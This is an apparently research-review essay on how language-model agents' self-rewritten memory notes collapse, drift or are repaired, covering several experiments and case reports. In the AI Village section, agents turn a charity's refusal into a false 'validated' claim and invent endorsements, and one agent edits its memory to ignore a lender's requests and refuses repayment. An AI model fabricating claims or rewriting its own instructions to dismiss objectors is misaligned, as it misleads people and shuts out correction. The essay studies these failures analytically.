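In *Can an LLM dream?*, Zou (2026) ran Claude Opus 5.5 through ten simulated days, each with about 130,000 tokens of conversation. Every night it read the day's transcript and its existing memory, then returned a list of items to add, update or merge. The transcript was not available the next day. The memory's size limit rose from 19,500 tokens on the first night to 117,000 on the last.

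Zou wanted to test Erik Hoel's theory that dreams distort the day's events so that the brain does not learn them too narrowly. Before some of the nightly rewrites, Zou corrupted between 5% and 40% of the messages in the transcript, using plausible wrong details in some runs and text from *Moby-Dick* in others. Neither kind of corruption helped the agent apply what it had learned to new tasks.

Wrong details harmed the agent's memory more than text from *Moby-Dick* did. After the tenth night, the agent answered 76% of questions correctly, whether Zou had left the transcripts alone or put the novel into 40% of the messages. It answered only 60% correctly when the same share contained wrong details. The model recognised the novel as out of place. In one run with the novel, its memory held 112 notes marking content as corrupted, although its instructions did not mention corruption. In a run with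 wrong details, it held one such note.

The agent often relied on wrong details even when the correct one was still in the transcript. For 67 questions, Zou had altered some of the messages containing the answer and left at least one intact. The agent answered 40% of them correctly, compared with 75% when the transcript was clean. When Zou used *Moby-Dick* as the corruption, it answered 79% of such questions correctly.

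Zou compares this to the misinformation effect in witnesses. The comparison holds only partly, because the agent usually read both versions in the same transcript, before it had stored either. It was more like someone who hears two conflicting accounts on the same evening and has to write down one. The agent also had instructions to keep the newer version when something had changed, so a wrong detail late in the day could look like a legitimate update, and choosing it was not always careless.

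The runs without corruption are more relevant to whether rewriting degrades a memory. Accuracy fell by 8 points between the evening, when the agent still had the transcript, and the next morning, when it had only its memory. There was no downward trend after that, so most of the loss came from the first writing. Average recall was between 59% and 89% for information from one to ten nights earlier, and the agent recalled the oldest information no worse than the newest.

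An old fact might have been rewritten only once or twice, not ten times, because items the model did not mention in its nightly list stayed exactly as they were. The growing size limit also left room for old material. But many real agents could work this way, and the result is a useful counterexample to the idea that regularly updated notes inevitably decay.

### The number of reads

No published experiment appears to have varied how many times an agent reads a note while keeping everything else the same. In these four studies, the rewrites followed new puzzles, finished sessions, rounds that the researchers started, or the end of a simulated day. The OpenCode agents behaved most like the supplier agent because they could revise their notes whenever they chose, but they also received new puzzles throughout. Zou's agent read its entire memory every morning, so two notes of the same age had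 been read equally often.

AgingBench is designed so that its checkpoints leave the memory unchanged, which means it cannot measure an effect of reading. One of the systems, MemoryOS, changes its internal state when it retrieves something, so Zhu and colleagues put their questions to a copy. That is the right choice for measuring the effects of updates, but it discards the changes that a study of reading would need. Comparing the copy with the original after the questions would have been a first step toward such a study.

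Two other studies track how often an agent uses or updates its memory, but neither measures whether repeated use distorts a note. *When Evidence Changes* (2026) compares the cost of repeatedly using a stored memory with that of rereading the full record. When the record included about 10,000 tokens of irrelevant documents, the memory became cheaper after 2 to 14 uses. *AMemGym* (2026) varies how often an agent updates its memory, and reports that less frequent updates made it harder for the agent to retrieve what it needed. Song and colleagues' system changes after each retrieval, but only in the links between notes.

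*Probing Stability-Plasticity Tradeoffs in Agent Memory through Cognitive Experimental Paradigms* (2026), which adapts psychologists' experiments to agents, has the closest design. In one test, based on reconsolidation, the agent may explicitly recall an old memory before new evidence appears. Comparing it with agents that did not recall the memory first could show whether recall makes a memory easier to change. But as in most of the human experiments, new information follows the recall, so the test would not show what recall does by itself.

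Researchers could fairly easily measure how often an agent edits a note after reading it when nothing new has happened. They could give an agent a set of finished notes and questions that the notes already answer, leave it free to edit, and count the edits. They could then have another agent rewrite an identical set of notes at the same times, without any questions to answer. If both sets deteriorated equally, the harm would come from the rewriting, and reading would matter only because it prompts the agent to rewrite.

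## Case reports of agents damaging their own notes

Nobody has yet run the experiment on repeated reading, but there are records of individual agents that read and edited their own notes during long runs. In the best-documented cases, readers can trace where an error came from, whether later edits changed it, and what the agent did as a result.

### From 18,282 tokens to 122

The most drastic loss happened in a single rewrite. In *Agentic Context Engineering*, Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025) ran Dynamic Cheatsheet on AppWorld's simulated apps and had the model rewrite its whole sheet of advice at each step. By step 60 the sheet had 18,282 tokens, and the agent scored 66.7%, compared with 63.7% without notes. The next version had 122 tokens, and the score fell to 57.1%. The paper calls this "context collapse".

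These scores correspond exactly to 112, 107 and 96 successes out of 168, the number of tasks in AppWorld's standard test set. If the researchers tested the notes on that set, the agent completed 16 fewer tasks after the collapse. It had completed five more tasks with the long sheet than with no sheet, but it completed 11 fewer with the short sheet than with none. The short sheet may have been misleading, although a gap of 11 tasks could also be chance.

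Zhang and colleagues explain that a model tends to compress a long text when it has to rewrite it in full. *Dynamic Cheatsheet* had already described another way to lose the text. Models sometimes wrote a remark such as "Previous content [...] preserved" instead of copying out the old advice. The software then replaced the old version with the new one, so the remark referred to text that no longer existed.

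Either way, the sheet grew long and then suddenly collapsed, which does not fit the small, steady losses of the survival formula. The loss is more like that of the notebook in AgingBench that lost 86 notes in one update. The agent also could not restore the advice, because this version of Dynamic Cheatsheet lets the model see earlier problems and solutions only if the sheet has kept them.

Zhang and colleagues propose a replacement, ACE, in which the model writes only new or changed entries and ordinary code merges them into the list. Because they were proposing a replacement, they had a reason to pick a striking failure of the older method. They argue that any system in which a model rewrites all its notes runs the same risk, but this example comes from one run.

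### False beliefs in Pokémon

Two public projects had language models play Pokémon games from the 1990s, which can take a model hundreds of hours. An independent developer ran one of them, Gemini Plays Pokémon. Gemini 2.5 Pro summarised its actions every 100 turns, and the software then cleared those actions from the model's context. Every 1,000 turns, the system compressed the existing summaries again. The model also kept a list of goals.

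In the game, a thirsty guard blocks the way until the player brings him a drink from a vending machine. In later remakes he wants tea, which does not exist in the original. According to Google's technical report *Gemini 2.5* (2025), the model repeatedly concluded that it needed the tea and spent many hours looking for it. This error came from what the model had learned in training, not from rewriting its notes. In a second run, the model had instructions to play as if it were new to the game, and it avoided several mistakes of this kind.

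Once a false belief had entered the summary and the goals, it could take a very long time to remove, which the report calls "context poisoning". The model would repeat the same false statement and pursue impossible goals. It once planned to walk in and out of a house to try to make a guard move. A second copy of Gemini looked for errors every 25 turns, but some of the fixations came from this critic. It read the same context as the player, so it had little to check the player's beliefs against.

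The report does not include the successive summaries, so it is hard to tell whether each compression altered a false belief or just copied it. The tea example looks more like copying, because the belief was completely wrong from the start.

In the other project, Claude Plays Pokémon, the model edits its notes directly. Liu's *Claude Plays Pokemon* describes an early version in which every prompt included the notes, and Claude could add, edit or delete entries. In one example, the notes placed the player outside a Pokémon Center, where injured Pokémon can recover, but the player was outside an ordinary house. A few steps later Claude tried to go in, nothing happened, and it realized its mistake, which it could not have discovered by rereading the note.

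Another mistake did more harm. In its third run, Claude 3.7 Sonnet spent more than 24 hours in a cave called Mt. Moon, then deliberately let all its Pokémon faint, which returned it to a nearby Pokémon Center. Engadget's *Claude isn’t a great Pokémon player, and that’s okay* reports that Claude deleted all its notes on the cave, wrongly believing it had got through. The notes may have been accurate. Deleting notes on a finished task is sensible, and it did harm here only because Claude was wrong about where it was.

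A viewer recalls a similar loss in a comment on *A Year Late, Claude Finally Beats Pokemon*, which follows the project up to Claude Opus 4.7's victory in May 2026. Claude Opus 4.6 had written down what a certain floor switch looked like, and the note helped with later puzzles until the model deleted it in a clean-up. Opus 4.6 was stuck on such puzzles for months. The viewer was writing from memory, though, and mainly blamed poor reasoning, while the article attributes the difficulty to the model's vision.

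Good notes seem to have stayed reliable through frequent use. According to *Insights into Claude Opus 4.5 from Pokemon*, a single wrong assumption in a note could delay Claude for days, but Claude could follow a correct route again once it had written it down. Opus 4.7 solved the same switch puzzles several times from its notes. If each reading had slightly damaged the notes, these directions should have become less reliable with use, but neither account describes this.

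### A refusal and an unpaid loan

The AI Village is a public experiment in which agents from several companies pursue goals together, each with its own computer and memory. Tekofsky's *What Do We Tell the Humans?* traces a false claim that spread among them. The agents had emailed charities about an online tool that checks whether people qualify for benefits. Only Heifer International replied, and it turned them down in separate emails to Claude Opus 4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. Sonnet 4.5 reasoned that a polite refusal meant the charity had reviewed the tool, and told the other agents that Heifer had "validated" it. Dozens of emails later, Opus 4.1 was describing the tool as "Heifer International validated and deploying globally".

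The growing exaggeration was in the emails, although the case resembles a note that becomes more distorted each time an agent uses it. Opus 4.1's memory, which was part of all its prompts, still contained the true record of the refusal alongside the false claim, which had come from another agent, Sonnet 4.5.

The agents also invented users and endorsements when they promoted a puzzle game, often after five to ten accurate emails. No other agent had given them a false claim to build on, so writing a long series of promotional emails may be enough to produce exaggeration, whatever the notes contain.

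According to AI Digest's *Improve your memory!* (2026), by May 2026 Village agents added to their memory at the end of each session and rewrote it only if it had become too long. One agent found that a rewrite failed if the result was shorter than 7,500 characters, and a similar minimum would have blocked the 122-token sheet.

That August, an agent did change an important line in its memory. Claude Opus 4.6 was trading on Manifold, a prediction market that uses play money, and had taken out a loan there. An outside viewer, floomf2653, in *When AIs Enable Each Other's Misperceptions*, pieced together what happened from the Village's public logs:

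| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 6 August, 11:51 am | Opus 4.6 considers selling a holding at a loss, because the loan is due the next day |
| 1:55 pm | Someone breaks into its account and sends most of its money away |
| 2:24 pm | It refuses a request, relayed by another agent, to send the lender everything it has left |
| 3:24 pm | GLM-5.2, another agent, identifies a "coordinated 3-party pressure campaign" |
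| 3:57 pm | Opus 4.6 changes "IGNORE ALL SPAM" in its memory to "IGNORE ALL PRESSURE from loan campaign" |
| 7 August, 12:07 pm | It says it will not repay the loan, even if someone gives it the full amount |

The new wording covers much more than the old. A lender's request for repayment is not spam, but it could easily count as pressure. The idea came from GLM-5.2, whose job was to look after the other agents' well-being. The new line also made the error harder to correct, because it was an instruction for Opus 4.6 to disregard the people most likely to object.

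floomf2653 argues that the break-in, GLM-5.2's warning and the edit led directly to the refusal to pay. The timing supports this, and before the warning Opus 4.6 had sent the lender a small part of the money. But GLM-5.2's warnings also appeared in the group chat, where Opus 4.6 could read them without consulting its memory. When it refused, it said that paying would drain its account and conflict with its goal. The edit may have caused the refusal, or it may have recorded a decision that Opus 4.6 had already made.

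The episode also confused Claude Opus 4.5, which had passed on the request to pay the lender. The next day it found its own message in a chat, did not remember sending it and suspected that someone had impersonated it. floomf2653 attributes this to the agents' memories, which by then described such requests as part of an attack. The original message was intact, but Opus 4.5 doubted it because it contradicted those memories.

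### A diary that kept growing

Takase's *The Agent That Reads Its Own Diary* (2026) comes from a small Japanese calligraphy business with about a dozen agents. Each agent reads a set of files at the start of a session and updates them at the end, much as the supplier agent does, but these files grew instead of shrinking. Nine agents had session files of 9 to 122 kilobytes, the largest of which would be about 20,000 words of plain English.

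Takase thinks the agents imitated what they read, so a long diary led to another long entry. Instructions to write briefly had no effect. When the business emptied one agent's session file, it found that another file the agent loaded at startup had grown into a 66-kilobyte journal of 144 past sessions. Takase's explanation fits the puzzle experiment in which GPT-5.4 wrote better notes when it could not see its earlier ones.

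The timing of the updates might also matter. Sessions often ran past 300,000 tokens, and the agent wrote its closing entry when its context was fullest and its recall of details may have been weakest. But it also knew the most about the session then, and the business has not tested which effect is stronger.

In one session, an agent gave three wrong answers by repeating a line from its file that had gone out of date but had not been altered. Each time, it had to check the original source to get the right answer.

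Another agent's file had become a log of the agent's mistakes over about twenty sessions. The owner had noticed that this agent seemed hesitant and defensive. Takase suggests that reading the log made the agent more tentative, which led to more corrections and a longer log. If so, a file can do harm even when every entry is true. But the business measured only the size of the files, not their effect on the agents' work, and one of the agents concerned wrote the report.

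Some notes have no noticeable effect. *Memory Isn't Learning* (Meiklejohn, 2026) describes a bug that occurred five times, even though Claude saved a lesson after each failure and could reread its lessons at the start of every conversation.

### How often, and compared with what

People tend to write up the runs in which something goes wrong, so these cases cannot show how common such damage is. The AppWorld agent's notes collapsed once in about 60 rewrites, but the researchers reported this run because of the collapse, so we can't infer a risk of one in 60. A fair estimate would require choosing runs in advance and counting all the rewrites, including the uneventful ones. The Village's public logs might make this possible, since someone could pick sessions at random and compare each agent's memory before and after.

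It is equally hard to know what would have happened if the agent had left its notes alone. The AppWorld case comes closest to showing this, because the researchers scored the agent with its notes from before and after the collapse, but the long sheet might not have stayed useful through further updates. Comparing one Pokémon run with the next is less informative, because the developer changed the tools as well as the model. For example, Opus 4.7 could zoom in on the screen and save screenshots.

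A replay could provide the missing comparison for the loan. Researchers would need a saved copy of everything Opus 4.6 had in its context at 3:57 pm. They could run the agent from that copy many times with the old line in memory and many times with the new one, simulating the same messages from the lender. If the agent refused to pay as often with the old line as with the new one, the edit made no difference. A third set of runs, without GLM-5.2's warnings, would show how much the warnings contributed.

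## Whether a damaged note can be noticed and repaired

A computer can copy a file exactly, so an agent loses the original wording of a note only if its developer lets new versions replace old ones. The supplier note has 126 characters on its first day. Saving a full copy every morning for a year would take about 46 kilobytes, less than most photographs. Psychologists still disagree about whether new information can overwrite a human memory, but a developer can choose whether new versions overwrite an agent's notes. A saved copy is useful only if someone realises that the note is wrong and can find the right version.

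### What an agent notices

In *Don't Lose the Thread*, Zhu, Liang and colleagues (2026) corrupted an agent's notes to see whether it would notice. Their system, CORAL, gives the agent one tool for recording its plan and the facts it has confirmed, and another for clearing its context. Once the context is cleared, the agent has only its instructions, the question and its notes. They took successful runs on GAIA, a benchmark of questions that require research, and altered a note at different points.

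When researchers changed the plan just after the agent had written it, the agent followed the false plan to the end because it had not yet gathered any evidence to check it against. When they changed a confirmed fact several steps later, the agent often noticed, because the search results behind the fact were still in its context. When they changed a fact that the agent had recorded before clearing its context, the agent never recovered.

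The study is qualitative and gives no detection rates, so it is unclear what frequency "often" refers to. The paper also goes too far in calling errors after a reset undetectable in principle, because the agent could still search the web and might have found the mistake if something had prompted it to look. The researchers suggest storing a pointer to the evidence with each fact, which would make such a check easier.

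Keeping the history in context does not guarantee that an agent will find its mistakes. In another of the paper's tests, an agent without CORAL had to identify a company from indirect clues. On its fifth turn it chose Coca-Cola, but the correct answer was Bumble Bee Seafoods. Although it kept all its search results, it spent more than thirty turns investigating the wrong company and then gave up.

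The supplier agent starts every morning as if it had just cleared its context. If someone changed "500 units" to "50 units" in its notes overnight, the agent would probably not notice until the foundry refused a discount.

### Restoring an earlier version

Suppose an agent has recorded a client's budget as $30,000, and a message raises it to $50,000. *Memory of Memory* (Qin and Lu, 2026) describes a system, P-Mem, that makes the new figure current and keeps the old one in storage, with a link between the two. If the client later says that $50,000 was a mistake, P-Mem follows the link back to $30,000, even if nobody mentions the old figure again.

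Qin and Lu tested this with 140 simple stories about household objects. Each story gave an object's location, then a false update, and later a message that the update had been wrong. That message did not repeat the original location. The table shows how often each system recovered it, counting only the cases in which the system had accepted the false update:

| What the memory kept | Correction came at once | Correction came after 32 other events |
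|---|---|---|
| Old value, linked to the new one | 100% | 100% |
| Current value only | 0% | 0% |
| All the original sentences | 97.9% | 92.0% |
| Old value, marked as invalid (Graphiti) | 0% | 0% |

Graphiti, an existing memory system, still had the old location but had no operation for making it current again, so keeping the old value was necessary but not enough. The plain store of sentences did nearly as well as P-Mem, so most of the benefit came from keeping the text.

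The links were more useful when a fact had changed many times. After eight changes, a model that searched the original sentences gave the current location 25% of the time, while P-Mem was always right. The search had found the relevant sentences, but the small model could not work out their order. When the researchers put the sentences in order, the model scored 94%.

These stories test repair but not detection, because a message always points out the mistake. P-Mem would keep "Diana" in the supplier note until someone objected. In ordinary conversations, where people mention changes in passing, it missed some changes and stored others as separate facts. It answered 52.6% of questions about updated facts correctly from its stored values, while the same model answered 69.2% correctly when it searched the original messages.

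*MEMOIR* describes a reversible way to retire old notes. When a newer note appears to replace an older one, the system asks a language model in three different ways whether the older one is obsolete. If at least two answers are yes, it marks the older note as inactive but does not delete it. In a preliminary test, the system retired 24 notes and prevented 68 of 82 retrievals of outdated information. The results do not show how well it can restore a note retired by mistake, and the paper says a full evaluation is still to come.

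### Going back to the source

Earlier versions of a note can't restore a detail that the first version left out. *From Lossy to Verified* (Zhu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a summary that reduces "severe peanut allergy" to "dietary preferences". An agent with only this summary cannot tell whether a snack is safe.

The TierMem system keeps the full conversation in pages that never change and links each summary to the pages it came from. A small model called the router reads the question and the relevant summaries, then decides whether the summaries are enough to answer it or the system should consult the pages, starting with the linked ones.

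On LoCoMo, the benchmark of long conversations, TierMem answered 85.1% of questions correctly. Using the summaries alone gave 75.5%, and always consulting the pages gave 87.3%. TierMem therefore recovered about four-fifths of the accuracy lost by summarising. It used a reported 54% fewer input tokens than always consulting the pages, but that figure leaves out the tokens the router reads. Including them, the saving is about 46%.

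Without the links, the system had to search all the pages, and its accuracy on the questions it sent there fell modestly, from 81.7% to 77.5%.

The router caught only 72% of the cases in which the summaries were inadequate and the pages had the answer. It also decides without seeing the pages, so it may accept a specific but false summary because it looks complete, as "5% off orders above 50 units" does. HiMem has the same weakness, because it also consults the original conversation only when its notes seem insufficient. TierMem can write what it finds in the pages back into its summaries, but the researchers switched this feature off for the main tests, so those results show that the links improve answers but don't show whether they improve the notes.

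### Checking an edit before saving it

It would be better to catch a bad edit before it replaces a good note. *Always-On Agents* reports that few systems have a separate check at this point, and that most work on the problem relies on filtering notes when the agent retrieves them.

Lam and colleagues propose a more thorough system called SSGM. Before saving an edit, the system would compare it with protected facts and reject it if it contradicted them. An append-only log would keep the original observations, and the system would periodically correct its working notes against this log. It would also restrict which notes an agent could read, based on their age and the agent's permissions.

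Lam and colleagues argue that the periodic corrections would limit drift. If each edit adds an error of at most $\varepsilon$, then $T$ edits could add up to $T\varepsilon$. If the system corrects the notes every $N$ edits and leaves a remaining error of at most $r$, the limit becomes

$$N\varepsilon + r$$

For example, if each edit adds up to 1% error and each correction leaves up to 2%, correcting every ten edits keeps the error below 12%. Without corrections, it could reach 50% after 50 edits. But the argument assumes that the corrections work, which is the main thing a test would need to show. Lam and colleagues ran no experiments and leave for future work whether the checks limit drift, whether restricted access prevents leaks, and how much the checks slow the agent down. TierMem and MEMOIR test related components, but not the limit on drift.

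The supplier note shows what a check has to cover. Suppose an email reports that a delivery in April was late because a furnace broke. The agent proposes to replace the first day's note with "Three of ten deliveries late, in January and April. Dana can get 5% off." Before saving this, a checker compares it with the emails:

| Detail | Emails | Proposed edit | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Late deliveries | Two of nine, then one more | Three of ten | Accept |
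| Dates | January and April | January and April | Accept |
| Causes | Floods closed the road; a furnace broke | None | Restore |
| Discount | Usually 5% above 500 units | 5% | Restore the condition |

The checker sends the draft back, and the agent revises it: "Three of ten deliveries late: two in January (floods closed the road) and one in April (furnace broke). Dana can usually get 5% off orders above 500 units." The system saves the revised note with links to the emails and keeps the previous version.

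SSGM's contradiction check could have accepted the first draft, since nothing in it contradicts the emails. Liu and Zhao use a stricter standard, under which the evidence must support every part of a memory's meaning. That would catch the unconditional discount but not the missing floods, because leaving out a detail adds no claim that needs support. A checker therefore has to look for unsupported claims in the new note and for details lost from the old one. It needs the emails as well as the old note, because if the old note already had "Diana", a faithful edit would preserve the mistake.

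MEMOIR checks merged notes for omissions by querying a language model in three ways about whether anything has been lost. At least two of the answers must be no. At least 45% of the important words from the original notes must also remain, and the merged note must be at least 10% shorter.

An independent model found no losses in 100 merges that had passed these checks, but found losses in 18 of 100 unchecked merges. With a sample of only 100, the true loss rate for checked merges could still be as high as about 3%. Another measure did show some damage: of 1,120 test questions that could be answered from the notes before merging, three became unanswerable after checked merges and 24 after unchecked ones. Checked merges shortened the active notes almost as much as unchecked ones did (1.42% versus 1.55%). Both reductions were small because the conversations contained little repetition.

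### Repairing notes or rereading the evidence

When a source changes, an agent can repair the notes based on it or ignore the notes and reread the source. *When Evidence Changes* compares these options using records from intensive care units. Two small models listed patients' medications before and after a document was withdrawn or replaced.

Rewriting only the notes that depended on the changed document used the fewest tokens of any repair method, between a tenth and a fifth as many as rebuilding all the notes. But on short records, the whole process, including first writing the notes and adding them to every prompt, took 3.5 to 4.3 times as many tokens as rereading the records.

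When the researchers added enough irrelevant documents, using notes became cheaper than rereading everything, but partly because some content was lost. On the longer records, 225 of 520 attempts to extract notes from the added documents hit the output limit and stopped early. Rereading only the relevant documents was still the cheapest option, and on the longest records it cost about 5% as much as rereading everything.

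In one experiment, the researchers replaced a prescription with a version at twice the strength for each of 13 patients. Both models gave the new strength for all 13 when they reread the records. With repaired notes, one model gave it for nine patients and the other for eight. In every miss, the notes shown to the model included the correct strength, but the model left it out of its answer. A later test with other patients found a difference in the same direction, but it was not statistically significant.

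Repair was still much better than leaving the old notes in use. With the old notes, neither model ever gave the new strength, and each gave the old strength for eight patients.

In these experiments, the record system tells the agent which document has changed. An agent that has distorted its own note gets no such message, because its sources have not changed. For a note as short as the supplier agent's, the simplest protection may be to reread the foundry's emails whenever the note needs an update.

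### What it costs to keep everything

Storage is usually a small part of the resources needed. For a history of about 48 conversations, P-Mem needed roughly 3.4 megabytes, mostly for its search index. Extracting the facts took about 157,000 tokens. P-Mem's searches use fewer tokens, but it would have to answer about 70 questions to make up for the extraction. MEMOIR's merges save no storage overall because it archives the originals.

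Old versions can also mislead the agent. *StaleBench* (Murshed, 2026) stored successive versions of real facts, such as which team an athlete played for, and asked for the current one. An ordinary search by similarity put an outdated version first for 53% of the questions. Sorting the two best matches by date put the current version first 92.5% of the time, but the old version was still in the results. One of the two models that answered from these results did worse than before the sorting.

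In another comparison, two systems ranked the same statement first for every question, but one also returned old versions further down. When the results showed no dates, the old versions lowered accuracy by 30 percentage points for one model and 66 for the other. A system should therefore keep old versions for repairs but leave them out of ordinary searches. A prototype by Chao and colleagues partly does this by marking each entry as active or stale. If a fact is no longer safe to rely on but nothing has replaced it, the prototype marks its current value as unknown.

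Keeping the originals also makes it harder to delete information on purpose. Qin and Lu point out that a request to erase private data would require removing it from old versions, the search index and anything derived from it.

An agent also cannot read its whole log every time. When Qin and Lu gave a small model an entire history of about 106,000 tokens, it answered 27% of questions correctly, compared with 52.6% when a search selected twelve messages. Larger models may do better, but reading everything would still be slow and expensive. Inhar (2026) argues in *Agentic Memory Should Localize Compression* that some compression is unavoidable and that developers should limit how far each update can spread. Keeping a separate note for each foundry is a simple way to do this, since a bad edit to one cannot damage the others. A summary can also be more useful than the log, because it lets someone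 planning an order learn that the road floods in January without reading every email about it.

If an agent checked every note against its source, its notes would save much less work. *When Is a Memory Safe Enough to Act On?* (2026) proposes checking a stored claim only before an action that has outside consequences, and only if a mistake would do enough harm to justify the check. The supplier agent could draft a reminder to Dana from its note alone, but look up the email before committing to a large order that depends on the discount. If the stakes are higher still, abandoning the action without checking can be the better choice under the paper's model.
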